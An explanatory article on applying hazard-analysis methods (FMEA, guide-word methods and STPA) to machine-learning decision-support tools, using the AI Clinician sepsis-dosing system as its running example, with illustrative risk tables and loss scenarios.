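# Hazard analysis of machine-learning decision-support tools in safety-critical operations

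## What a hazard analysis of an advisory tool covers

In hazard analysis, a part of safety engineering, analysts work out before an accident how a system could kill people or wreck equipment. The techniques go back to the 1950s, and engineers first used them on machinery. A decision-support tool, also called an advisory tool, is harder to analyze. It is software that recommends, predicts or warns but leaves the decision to a person. That person, the operator, may be a clinician, an air traffic controller or someone in a plant control room.

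An advisory tool may recommend opening a valve or injecting a drug, but an operator decides whether to do it. Any harm therefore depends on how the operator responds, and the operator could in principle have acted differently, so the software's error rate alone is very little help in estimating the risk. Analysts have to study the software, the operator and the working conditions together, which is easier with a concrete case.

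### The running example: the AI Clinician

Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In intensive care, doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that suggests both doses. The program uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from many past or simulated trials which actions earn the highest reward. It learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston, and the reward was survival at 90 days.

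The program divides a patient's stay into four-hour blocks. For each block, it averages or totals the readings for 48 variables from the electronic record, including age, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and the treatment so far. It then assigns the patient to one of 750 typical states and picks the treatment with the best expected survival from 25 options, which combine five bands of fluid dose with five bands of vasopressor dose. For each state, the developers removed treatments that clinicians had hardly ever given, but some of the program's suggestions are still uncommon in practice. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 237 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the suggested treatment no more than 5% of the time.

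The doctor in charge of the patient makes the final decision, and usually has information that the program lacks. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) give several examples in *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Nobody can log the fluid that a patient loses through skin and breath, so the recorded fluid balance is inaccurate, and the program could suggest more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged. The mathematics also assumes that only the patient's present state matters, not how the patient reached it, which could produce abrupt swings in the vasopressor dose. A clinician might dismiss a freak blood result as a sampling error, but the program may treat it as accurate. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence* that current sepsis models also cannot distinguish a reversible illness from the last days of a dying patient.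 They want future models to include advance directives and treatment preferences as well.

The developers of the AI Clinician, a research system, wrote in 2019 that it was "nowhere near ready as a medical device" and conceded that four-hour blocks are "quite coarse". Imperial College London planned to run the program in "shadow mode" in a first hospital study, *AI Clinician XP1*, with its output hidden from the doctors on duty. A second study, *AI Clinician XP2*, would put it on bedside computers in four intensive-care units. The college last updated that study's registry entry in February 2023, before recruitment had begun.

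### How advice contributes to an accident

The most obvious way an advisory tool can cause harm is by giving wrong advice that the operator follows. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive-care doctors written patient cases, some with the AI Clinician's suggestion and some without. The suggestion changed the fluid dose they prescribed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, and also changed the vasopressor dose. Because there is no agreed correct dose for these patients, the experiment shows that the advice influenced doctors but not whether that influence was harmful.

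In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested a sepsis tool on 228 American critical care physicians. They deliberately used hard cases, for which a panel of experts had rated every possible treatment. Always following the tool's single recommendation would have led to an optimal treatment 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw the recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without advice, though that difference could be due to chance. Those who saw the recommendation chose that exact treatment more often than those who did not see it, and about as readily when it was poor as when it was good. But many who received poor advice settled on a neighbouring dose, which was often better. A hazard analysis that records advice only as "followed" or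 "rejected" would miss these partial adjustments.

An advisory tool can also give wrong advice by failing to warn. The 2025 review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes an independent check in which the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning tool widely used in hospitals, caught only 33% of sepsis cases. A nurse who is reassured by the absence of an alarm is relying on the tool as much as one who acts on an alarm.

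Harm can also occur when the operator ignores correct advice or acts on it late. The same review describes a study by Adams and colleagues of another sepsis alarm, TREWS, across more than 590,000 patient encounters. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. Clinicians chose which alerts to act on, so part of that gap may reflect differences between the patients.

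Sometimes the tool itself causes the delay. If the AI Clinician issues one suggestion per four-hour block, a patient whose blood pressure collapses just after a block begins could wait nearly four hours for advice that reflects the collapse. A short collapse may barely change the block's average.

The analysis also covers the loss of a tool that people have come to depend on. After some years of routine use, a unit could have junior doctors who have seldom set a vasopressor dose unaided. If the records system goes down and the tool becomes unavailable, they must set the dose from memory. The tool's absence then contributes to the outcome, even though it gave no wrong advice.

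### Losses, hazards and two kinds of count

Analysts distinguish losses from hazards. A loss is an outcome the organisation wants to prevent, such as a patient's death. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss when combined with a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions. For the AI Clinician, one hazard is a septic patient with low blood pressure who is getting neither enough fluid nor enough vasopressor. A bad suggestion on the screen is not yet a hazard by this definition, because the doctor may discard it and leave the patient no worse off.

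A failure scenario describes a chain of causes that leads to the hazard. For example, a faulty sensor reports a normal blood pressure, the tool suggests no vasopressor, and a tired doctor accepts the suggestion without looking at the patient. Severity is how bad the resulting loss would be. Exposure is the number of uses, decisions or hours in which an event could have happened, and is the denominator of any rate.

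The scenario count is the number of distinct scenarios that analysts have written down. The event count is the number of times something happened, in tests or in use. A study by Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, shows how far apart the two can be. The team, which included developers of the AI Clinician, wrote down four hazardous scenarios and searched old hospital records for them. In one, a patient with high blood pressure receives the maximum dose of vasopressor. Human clinicians had done this 2,986 times in 118,869 decisions where it was possible, or 2.5%. In another, a patient with low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid in the circulation receives no fluid. That had happened only 356 times, but in just 661 decisions, a rate of 53.8%. The vasopressor scenario has eight times as many events, the fluid scenario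 has a rate about twenty times higher, and each adds exactly one to the scenario count. (Some of these decisions were probably deliberate: certain brain injuries call for high blood pressure.)

The number of items listed also depends on how finely the analysts divide them. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used a language model to list hazards for an app that recommends hiking trails. They obtained 1,159, then merged similar entries until 50 remained, which did not change how dangerous the app was.

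### What analysts write down first

Before any of this work can start, the analysts must define what they are analysing. The definition needs at least five entries, which the table gives for the AI Clinician, largely from the plan for the bedside study.

| Entry | What it records | The AI Clinician at the bedside |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The decision that the tool advises on, and how often | Fluid and vasopressor doses, in four-hour blocks |
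| Users | Who receives the advice | Senior registrars, intensive-care fellows and consultants; nurses only in later studies |
| Operating envelope | The conditions for which developers designed and tested the tool | Adults within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis, receiving full treatment and likely to survive the first day; no planned surgical admissions |
| Time to reject | How long the operator has before the advice takes effect | For each unit to establish; doctors in experiments took roughly a minute and a half per case |
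| Authority | Who may overrule the advice, and whom others must ask | The doctor in charge; experienced nurses may adjust vasopressors within the prescription |

The operating envelope is harder to define than it seems. Sivaraman and colleagues also compared their tool's recommendations with the original doctors' decisions in the records of 6,928 patients. The tool did better overall, but its advantage disappeared among patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems and among those for whom the reasonable treatments varied widely. There was no such drop among patients with high scores on the standard scale of illness severity, so an envelope that excluded the most severely ill would have excluded the wrong patients.

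Analysts need to know how long a doctor has to make a decision on a busy ward, which the experiments did not measure. Sivaraman and colleagues recorded a median of 106 seconds per decision, and the doctors in the study by Nagendran and colleagues took about 80 seconds, but both groups worked through written cases on a computer without interruption. Habli and colleagues see a dilemma in which clinicians either take the time to form their own opinion, so the tool adds little, or accept its advice blindly. The physicians who adjusted poor advice suggest some middle ground, but only when clinicians have a minute or two to think.

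A clinician's ability to overrule an advisory tool can depend on their role and the time of day. Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, interviewed a handful of doctors and nurses at three London hospitals about the AI Clinician. One junior nurse disagreed with its fluid suggestion because the patient might become overloaded. But nurses there work within limits a doctor sets, so a nurse who spots a bad dose may have to find someone with the power to change it. A first-year doctor would follow the tool at night only if its advice seemed sensible, and would prefer a colleague's second opinion, but fewer colleagues are around then. The sample is tiny, but it is enough to show that "the clinician can always overrule it" is too vague an entry in a hazard analysis.

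The record should also state what the analysis leaves out. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) advise analysts to document their assumptions and any losses they have explicitly excluded (passage reproduced by Eclipse, the open-source software foundation). Otherwise a later reader cannot tell whether the analysts judged a loss to be out of scope or never thought of it.

### Why major-accident sectors look elsewhere for methods

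*Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025), by three safety specialists at the Norwegian energy company Equinor, finds existing guidance on AI risk a poor fit for their work. In oil and gas, a major accident is an event such as a large fire, spill or explosion that kills or seriously injures several people, or seriously damages the environment or property. The paper argues that the European Union's AI Act ties risk to threats against societal and human values, and that the OECD's classification mainly serves policymakers. The framework from the US standards institute NIST has hundreds of entries, too many to keep up with in practice. Testing a model's predictions under laboratory conditions is too narrow, because it leaves out the plant, the crew and the routines around the tool.

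They are a little hard on the AI Act, which names health and safety alongside fundamental rights. Their other objection, which matters more for advisory tools, is that much of the existing guidance treats the human operator as the last barrier against a bad output and assumes that meaningful oversight is possible. A hazard analysis should examine that assumption.

Ringstad and colleagues prefer to fit AI into the safety barriers that the industry already manages, meaning the equipment and human tasks that stop an incident or limit its consequences. A program that shuts down equipment by itself is a barrier element. A program that helps control-room staff interpret a flood of alarms affects how well they perform a barrier task, and advisory tools usually belong in this second category. The analyst then identifies what could weaken performance of that task: technical factors such as training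 data with few examples of abnormal operation, interaction factors such as overreliance, and organisational factors such as loss of skill or unclear responsibilities. The proposal is a sketch with no worked case, and Ringstad and colleagues say that practical tools still need to be developed.

Safety engineering has established methods for finding hazardous scenarios. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list how each part or function can fail and trace the effects. In guide-word methods, such as the well-known hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they use words such as "no", "more" and "late" to help them imagine departures from what the designers intended. Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for unsafe decisions and commands in a control loop, even when no part has failed.

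Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that HAZOP and other tools from the same era rest on assumptions about accident causes that are no longer complete. Leveson developed STPA and so has a stake in this argument, but it is worth considering because a patient can receive too much fluid even when the AI Clinician computes exactly what its designers specified and the doctor follows the unit's procedure.

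## Finding failures function by function with FMEA and guide words

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) has seven steps, as Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) set out in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*:

1. List the functions of the system, or the steps of the process.
2. Write down the ways in which each function could fail. These are the failure modes.
3. Describe the effect of each failure mode and rate its severity.
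4. Find the cause and rate how often it occurs.
5. List the controls that could reveal the failure and rate how well they work.
6. Multiply the three ratings to get the risk priority number.
7. Propose remedies, starting with the highest numbers.

Each rating runs from 1 to 10. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, use scales that American medical physicists drew up for radiotherapy. An occurrence rating of 1 means that a failure happens less than 0.01% of the time, and 10 means more than 5%. Severity runs from no effect to catastrophe. The detection rating rises as failures get harder to notice, and reaches 10 when staff would catch 20% of them or fewer. (Rismani and colleagues describe the detection scale the other way round, which would move easily noticed failures up the ranking, so a team should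 agree on the direction before anyone fills in a number.)

Mercolli and colleagues ignore existing safeguards in the first round so that these do not bias the ratings. This approach is awkward for an advisory tool, because the main safeguard is the doctor who reads the advice. The table below covers three functions of the AI Clinician, with detection ratings that assume a doctor is at the bedside. All the ratings are illustrative, and a real team of clinicians and engineers would debate each one.

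| Function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing controls | Severity × occurrence × detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read blood pressure from the record | Tool takes a low pressure for a normal one | Faulty pressure sensor | Tool suggests no vasopressor; organs fail for lack of blood flow | Doctor examines the patient; nurse repeats the reading with a cuff | 10 × 2 × 7 = 140 |
| Recommend a fluid dose | Tool suggests the highest dose for a patient who already has too much fluid | Recorded fluid balance is wrong | Fluid builds up and damages organs | Doctor sees the swelling | 8 × 4 × 3 = 96 |
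| Recommend a vasopressor dose | Dose jumps sharply from one four-hour block to the next | Model considers only the patient's present state | Dangerously high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm | Doctor compares the suggestion with the current infusion rate | 8 × 9 × 3 = 216 |

The sensor failure gets a 7 for difficulty of detection because the bedside monitor may show the same false reading that the tool receives. Published ratings can serve as a starting point. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* (Waseem, Ul Islam and colleagues, 2025) gives corrupted clinical data 8 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 8 for difficulty of detection. But those figures cover health records in general, and one unit's pressure sensors may be far more reliable.

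A full FMEA table is long. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* (Yousefinezhadi, Jannesar Nobari and colleagues, 2016) reports 378 potential failure modes across 180 activities in the ordinary work of one intensive-care unit in Tehran.

Even a long FMEA table can miss failures. The Radiation Planning Assistant is a web-based tool that drafts radiotherapy plans for hospital staff to review. An earlier expert analysis had listed 290 failure modes for it. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) asked four language models for more and got 190 suggestions, of which 79 were new and relevant. The three that the experts rated highest all concerned who was responsible for checking the tool's work. In the top one, with a risk priority number of 360, staff skip a quality check because they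 assume that the software or a colleague has done it. FMEA can therefore cover human failures, provided that someone lists the human task as a function. For the AI Clinician, the table needs rows for the function "doctor compares the suggestion with the patient".

### Harmful advice from a model that works as trained

The AI Clinician can make the vasopressor dose jump while working as its designers intended. This happens when the patient moves into another of the program's typical states, for which the best dose is far higher or lower. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), which presents a benchmark for learning algorithms, warns that vasopressor doses should change gradually, because abrupt changes can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, treated sudden dose changes as a major hazard of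 a similar sepsis model and redesigned the model to reduce them.

An analyst looking for a failed component will not find one here. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a similar case in maintenance. A software assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician does the wrong thing, although each part seems to have worked. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability is meaningless unless the team also defines failure and the system's operating conditions.

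For an advisory tool, it makes sense to define a failure mode as an output that is unacceptable in its context. The team then has to write an entry like "tool suggests almost no treatment for a patient with very low blood pressure", because "model malfunctions" is too vague. Festor and colleagues define that example as a recommendation of no vasopressor and at most 20 millilitres of fluid an hour for a patient with a mean arterial pressure below 55 millimetres of mercury (the traditional target is above 65). Analysts can apply such a rule to thousands of recommendations without knowing how the model arrived at them. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) uses similar rules for extreme underdosing and overdosing to evaluate sepsis treatment recommendations.

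But a threshold captures only part of the context. In the hospital records that Festor and colleagues searched, human clinicians broke the underdosing rule in 15,630 (54%) of the 29,089 decisions where pressure was that low. These patients tended to be less ill in other respects, and the team suggests that doctors may have tolerated the low pressure on purpose. The records cannot show whether undertreatment was widespread or the rule left out something the doctors knew.

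### Guide words

Guide words help analysts think of unacceptable outputs, which the new definition of failure does not do. In HAZOP, which dates from the 1960s and became standard in the chemical industry, a team of experts divides the system into nodes and combines each guide word with the attributes of each node, as Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. The team has to work through the less obvious combinations as well as obvious ones such as "no flow" and "more pressure".

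Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD) adapts HAZOP to the information that passes between parts of a computer system, and cuts the number of guide words to five. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. The table below applies them to a single recommendation, the low dose of vasopressor that the AI Clinician should suggest at 08:00 for a patient with septic shock.

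| Guide word | Meaning | Possible deviation | How it could cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The information never arrives | A laboratory feed is down and no dose appears | The doctor takes the blank to mean that no change is needed |
| Commission | Information arrives when it should not | A dose appears for a patient whose pressure is low because of bleeding | The drug raises the pressure and hides the bleeding |
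| Early | The information arrives too soon | The dose appears before a fluid infusion has taken effect | The patient gets a drug that the fluid would have made unnecessary |
| Late | The information arrives too late | The dose appears after the doctor has already increased the infusion | The doctor increases it a second time |
| Value | The content is wrong | The tool suggests the highest dose | Excessive pressure causes bleeding or a stroke |

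"Early" and "late" can be relative to the clock or to other events. A recommendation due at 08:00 that appears on time is still late if the doctor acted at 07:55.

A team could apply all five guide words and still miss the sudden change in vasopressor dose. "Value" ought to reveal it, but each dose may look right for the patient's state at the time. The problem appears only when someone compares consecutive doses, so the team also has to apply the guide words to a series of recommendations. Stefanakos and colleagues acknowledge that SHARD depends on the analysts' imagination and on the finished system matching the design they analysed. If developers retrain a model after the analysis, the system may no longer match that design.

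The SHARD words describe the tool's output, and help less in finding out how a learned model came to be wrong. Qi and colleagues propose a version of HAZOP for this purpose, called HILLS, which has three levels. The system level covers users, hardware and data links. The life-cycle level covers stages of development, such as data collection, labelling and deployment. The innermost level covers the layers of a neural network. HILLS also adds guide words, including "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered) and "incapable" (for data that nobody can label). In their case study of an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to look for its dock, "wrong label" leads to low prediction accuracy. They call this a latent hazard, because it cannot cause an accident until it affects the vehicle's behaviour.

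Applying the guide word "incomplete" to the AI Clinician's data collection would lead a team to the fluid losses that nobody records. Applying "less" to the data would lead it to the treatments that clinicians hardly ever gave. The innermost level has no direct counterpart in the AI Clinician, because the program looks up one of 750 states and has no network layers. A team would instead have to examine how the program groups patients into those states.

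HILLS is less convincing on priorities. Qi and colleagues suggest that a hazard found at several nodes may occur more often and so may deserve attention sooner. This confuses the number of scenarios listed with the number of times the hazard occurs. In their table, "erratic trajectory" appears on three rows with the same node, deviation and cause. The rows differ only in the proposed remedy, which has no bearing on how often the vehicle goes off course.

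### Mapping what passes between operator and tool

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, focus on the exchanges between person and machine. They draw an activity diagram with one lane for the person and one for the machine, and mark every arrow that crosses between the lanes. For each crossing, they take failure modes from a general list, adapt them to the application, and trace their causes and effects.

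The order in which the doctor and the model exchange information matters. In the sepsis workflow that Jia and colleagues designed, the doctor chooses doses unaided, then sees the model's recommendation, and then makes the final decision. They chose this order so that later studies could measure how the advice changes doctors' behaviour. Most advisory systems show the recommendation first, so a bad recommendation reaches the user before they have formed an opinion to compare it with.

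Larwood and colleagues ask six questions about the machine's output. Accuracy is the probability of an acceptable output over a given range of inputs. They prefer "acceptable" to "correct" because some tasks have no single right answer. Sepsis dosing is one of these tasks. Bias means that the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern; the AI Clinician might, for example, regularly underdose people whose blood pressure is normally high. Variability concerns whether the same input can produce different outputs. Stability concerns whether a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output, as it could for a patient on the border between two of the 750 states. Uncertainty covers how the tool handles doubtful inputs and whether it reports its confidence.

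Robustness, the last of the six, is how well the tool performs near the edge of its operating envelope or just outside it. Larwood and colleagues point out that programs that work like a lookup table cannot respond to inputs they did not encounter in training. The AI Clinician has a related weakness, because it assigns even a very unusual patient to one of its 750 states and still suggests a dose.

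The analyst then asks whether the operator uses the output as the designer intended, under the headings use, misuse, abuse and disuse. Larwood and colleagues do not define these terms, but in their example misuse is acting on advice without understanding it, and disuse is ignoring the tool. Abuse presumably means deliberately using the tool for another purpose, such as when a hospital judges its doctors by how often they agree with the software.

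Larwood and colleagues use the example of an invented tool that advises air traffic controllers on the order of landings. It was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, in which an overloaded controller missed a chance to bring in an aircraft with a fuel emergency sooner. In the example, a pilot asks for an unplanned landing. The controller and the tool each work out where to fit the aircraft in, the tool displays its proposed sequence, and the controller chooses between the two plans. Larwood and colleagues list three failures that could occur when the controller looks at the display: the sequence keeps changing, the controller cannot understand it, or understanding it takes too long.

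Possible causes of an incomprehensible sequence include traffic data at the edge of the operating envelope and small changes in the data that keep reshuffling the order. The immediate effect is that the controller loses time, which cancels the benefit of the advice. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may stop looking at the tool, which is disuse. The same failure could also lead a controller to accept a sequence without understanding it, which is misuse. Disuse and misuse need different remedies, and a table that listed only "recommendation is incomprehensible" would omit both.

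The failure they trace in most detail is an operator not understanding the output in time, which none of their six questions covers. They invite other analysts to add questions, and one about this failure belongs on the list for any tool that people use under pressure. The example only illustrates the method, and they do not compare the method's results with those of another technique.

### Combinations of causes and changing habits

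An FMEA row follows one failure from cause to effect, but many accidents happen only when several failures combine. Mercolli and colleagues therefore add a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from harm to a patient to its causes. Its gates show whether any one cause is enough ("or") or all of them must be present ("and"). In their example, a model marks possible tumours on a scan and physicians interpret the result. The FMEA table lists an unreliable model and a physician's error on separate rows. Mercolli and colleagues conclude from the tree that careful interpretation could stop a faulty output from harming the patient.

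How much protection the doctor provides depends on whether the same cause can mislead both doctor and tool. Suppose the AI Clinician suggests a bad dose in 1 of every 100 blocks and doctors miss 1 bad dose in 10. If the errors are independent, a bad dose gets through once in 1,000 blocks. But if one faulty sensor feeds both the tool and the bedside monitor, the reading that produces the bad dose also makes it look reasonable to the doctor. If most bad doses arise this way, the rate could approach 1 in 100. Pan and colleagues, writing about systems of several AI agents, warn against multiplying reliabilities without evidence of independence. FMEA does not prompt analysts to look for the shared sensor. Rismani and colleagues note that a method that divides a system into parts leaves its users to imagine how the parts interact.

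The ratings also describe operators only as they behave at the time of the analysis. When a sepsis tool is new, doctors may examine the patient before they accept a fluid dose, and a detection rating of 3 would be fair. After two years of mostly sensible advice, they may only glance at the screen, and a rating of 7 might be fairer. That would raise the risk priority number from 96 to 224 without any change in the software.

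Because such a change is gradual, no single event prompts the team to revise the table. Nair and colleagues showed their highest-rated failures to two groups of radiotherapy staff in South Africa. Both groups had safeguards against skipped checks, but they agreed that staff could become complacent if responsibilities were unclear and the tool seemed to have "already checked everything". Analysts can partly compensate by dating each rating and revising it at fixed intervals, after watching how doctors use the advice.

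## Finding unsafe decisions with STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is based on the idea that accidents come from inadequate control, and that a broken part is only one way of losing control. Leveson and Thomas (2018) illustrate this with the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that had to slow its descent with engines and shut them off when sensors in its legs detected touchdown. Engineers knew that the legs would vibrate as they unfolded during the descent, causing the sensors to send a brief signal, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements. The software therefore treated the signal as a touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres above the ground. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) concludes from the same sequence that the legs, sensors and software all did what their specifications required.

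In STAMP, safety means keeping a system within limits, called constraints. For example, aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, and a patient's blood pressure must stay high enough to supply the organs. Whoever enforces a constraint needs a way to act and information about the result. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies STAMP to AI systems that work exactly as trained but lack adequate controls.

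STPA has four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions and write loss scenarios. They go back to earlier steps as they learn more.

### Step 1: losses and hazards

For the AI Clinician, the main loss is that a patient dies or suffers lasting organ damage. Two hazards are enough for this example:

- H-1: A septic patient with low blood pressure goes without enough treatment to raise it.
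- H-2: A patient's blood pressure is dangerously high.

Analysts restate each hazard as a constraint that would prevent it, such as "a septic patient with low blood pressure must get enough treatment to raise it". Leveson and Thomas suggest merging hazards if the list grows beyond about seven to ten. They also warn against naming a component or a human mistake in a hazard, because this narrows the search for causes before it starts.

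An analyst can easily list a cause as a hazard. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA to software that helps clinicians diagnose disease from medical images. Its first hazard is that the clinician relies too heavily on the system, which is a cause by the usual definition. Rewritten as a safety constraint, it becomes an instruction to the clinician not to do so, which gives a designer very little to work with.

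### Step 2: the control structure

The control structure is a diagram with the greatest authority at the top. Downward arrows are commands, upward arrows are feedback, and sideways arrows are other information. For the AI Clinician in routine use, hospital management would be at the top, the clinician in the middle and the patient at the bottom. The table lists the links.

| From | To | What passes | Kind of link |
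|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital management | Clinician | Treatment protocols, staffing, rules on using the tool | Control |
| Clinician | Hospital management | Incident reports | Feedback |
| Clinician | Patient | Fluid and vasopressor, through an infusion pump | Control |
| Patient | Clinician | Signs found on examination, such as swelling | Feedback |
| Patient | Monitor | Blood pressure, heart rate | Feedback |
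| Monitor | Clinician | Current readings and alarms | Feedback |
| Monitor | Record system | Stored readings | Feedback |
| Clinician | Record system | Doses given, notes | Other information |
| Record system | Tool | Readings for 48 variables | Feedback |
| Tool | Clinician | Suggested doses | Control or feedback, depending on the model |

An arrow shows only that a channel exists. Analysts do not assume that people obey the commands or that the feedback is accurate.

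Even a rough diagram can expose gaps in feedback. If a doctor rejects a suggestion because the patient visibly has too much fluid, the tool receives the dose the doctor gave instead but not the reason. Management sets the rules for using the tool, but the incident reports it receives are unlikely to mention bad advice that a doctor caught in time.

The table groups doctors and nurses together as one clinician, much as Leveson and Thomas start with a "flight crew" and separate the pilots later. A hospital team would soon have to separate doctors from nurses, because they have different authority over doses.

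Drawing the control structure takes knowledge of both the method and the ward. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* describes an STPA of a radiotherapy machine at a large public hospital. Four medical physicists with experience of hazard analysis drew the control structure. The hospital's team, mainly two physicists and two radiation therapists, worked with them to define the losses, hazards and boundaries.

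### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command, or a failure to give one, that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas recognise four types, and the table gives an example of each for the action "start or raise vasopressor".

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Clinician does not start or raise the vasopressor when the patient's pressure is below target despite enough fluid | H-1 |
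| Provided | Clinician raises the vasopressor when the patient's pressure is already well above target | H-2 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Clinician starts the vasopressor more than X minutes after the patient's pressure falls below target | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Clinician keeps the raised dose running after the patient's pressure has climbed well above target | H-2 |

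The unit's doctors would have to agree on a value for X. The last type applies only to actions that continue over time, such as an infusion.

Each entry names the person or device in control, the type, the action, the context and the hazard. The context needs the most care, because raising the vasopressor can save one patient and endanger another. It must describe the patient's real condition. "Clinician withholds vasopressor because the pressure seems normal" would be a bad entry, since it includes one possible cause of the action, which can lead analysts to overlook others.

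Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", but one type can contain several entries. Under "provided", for example, a team should also consider a dose that goes up by too little or too much. The team keeps an entry even if a safeguard exists, such as a nurse who would probably notice, because STPA is a worst-case analysis. The table therefore doesn't show how often any of these things happens.

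### Step 4: loss scenarios

In the last step, analysts explain how an unsafe control action could occur, or how a safe one could be carried out improperly or not at all. The illustrative scenarios below are for the first row of the table, in which the clinician does not start or raise the vasopressor.

The clinician may have bad information. Suppose a nurse raises the bed but leaves the pressure sensor where it was. The sensor is now below the level of the patient's heart and reads too high, so both the monitor and the tool show an adequate pressure. The sensor is not faulty. Thomas wants analysts to look for causes like this one, which involve no failure, as well as for failures.

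The clinician may also have good information but be unable to act on it. Suppose management requires a consultant's approval before anyone departs from the tool's advice. At three in the morning, the tool suggests giving no vasopressor. The registrar sees that the patient's blood pressure is falling and disagrees, but has to wait for the consultant to call back.

Sometimes the clinician makes the right decision and the patient still is not treated effectively. For example, the doctor orders a higher dose, but the nurse is busy with another patient and does not see the order. Or the pump delivers the drug, but the patient's blood vessels barely respond. The clinician has not withheld anything in either case, but both scenarios belong in the analysis because they lead to H-1.

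In the next scenario, every part works as designed:

1. From 04:00 to 07:40, the patient's mean arterial pressure is 75 millimetres of mercury. It then drops to 52 and stays there.
2. At 08:00 the tool averages the four-hour block. The result is 73, comfortably above the usual target of 65, and the tool suggests no vasopressor.
3. The doctor looks at the monitor, which correctly shows 52, and then at the suggestion, which carries the time 08:00.
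4. The doctor assumes that the tool has taken the latest reading into account, decides that the drop is a passing dip and leaves the vasopressor off.

The patient's organs are short of blood even though the monitor measured correctly, the record system stored the readings, and the tool averaged them as its designers intended. The doctor also looked at both the readings and the advice before deciding.

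Thomas insists that analysts who find a mistaken belief, such as the doctor's, also ask where it came from, because otherwise nobody can prevent it. In this case, the screen shows when the tool issued the suggestion but not which hours of data it used, and developers can add that information.

The people who know the answers often don't know STPA. Thomas reports that specialists on one real project came up with causes of this kind in under 15 minutes. A stricter version of the step, with fixed wording for each class of scenario, often revealed flaws that teams had not known about, but it adds rules and takes longer to teach.

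### What the clinician believes

Leveson and Thomas use the term "process model" for a controller's representation of the thing it controls, which in a person is a mental model. A clinician who uses an advisory tool can be wrong about the tool as well as the patient. At 08:00 the doctor was right about the patient's current pressure but wrong about what the tool had taken into account, and therefore misjudged how long the pressure would stay low.

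Wrong beliefs about a machine can be as dangerous as wrong beliefs about the situation. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, which kept the thrust reversers from deploying. The pilots expected the reversers to work as usual and raised engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forward, and it eventually hit a highway embankment.

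The process model gives a more useful explanation of that accident than "pilot error" does, because the analyst has to write down what the person believed and why. Leveson and Thomas list four ways a false belief can arise: the information was wrong, the person misread or ignored correct information, the information came late or not at all, or the system never provided it. The 08:00 scenario is an example of the last, because the screen did not show the period that the data covered.

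Thomas also applies the four types of unsafe control action to the way a belief changes. A doctor may start out assuming that the tool uses the latest reading and never receive information that corrects this. The doctor may learn the truth too late, after the patient has deteriorated. Or the belief may have been correct until a software update, and the doctor may hold it for too long afterwards.

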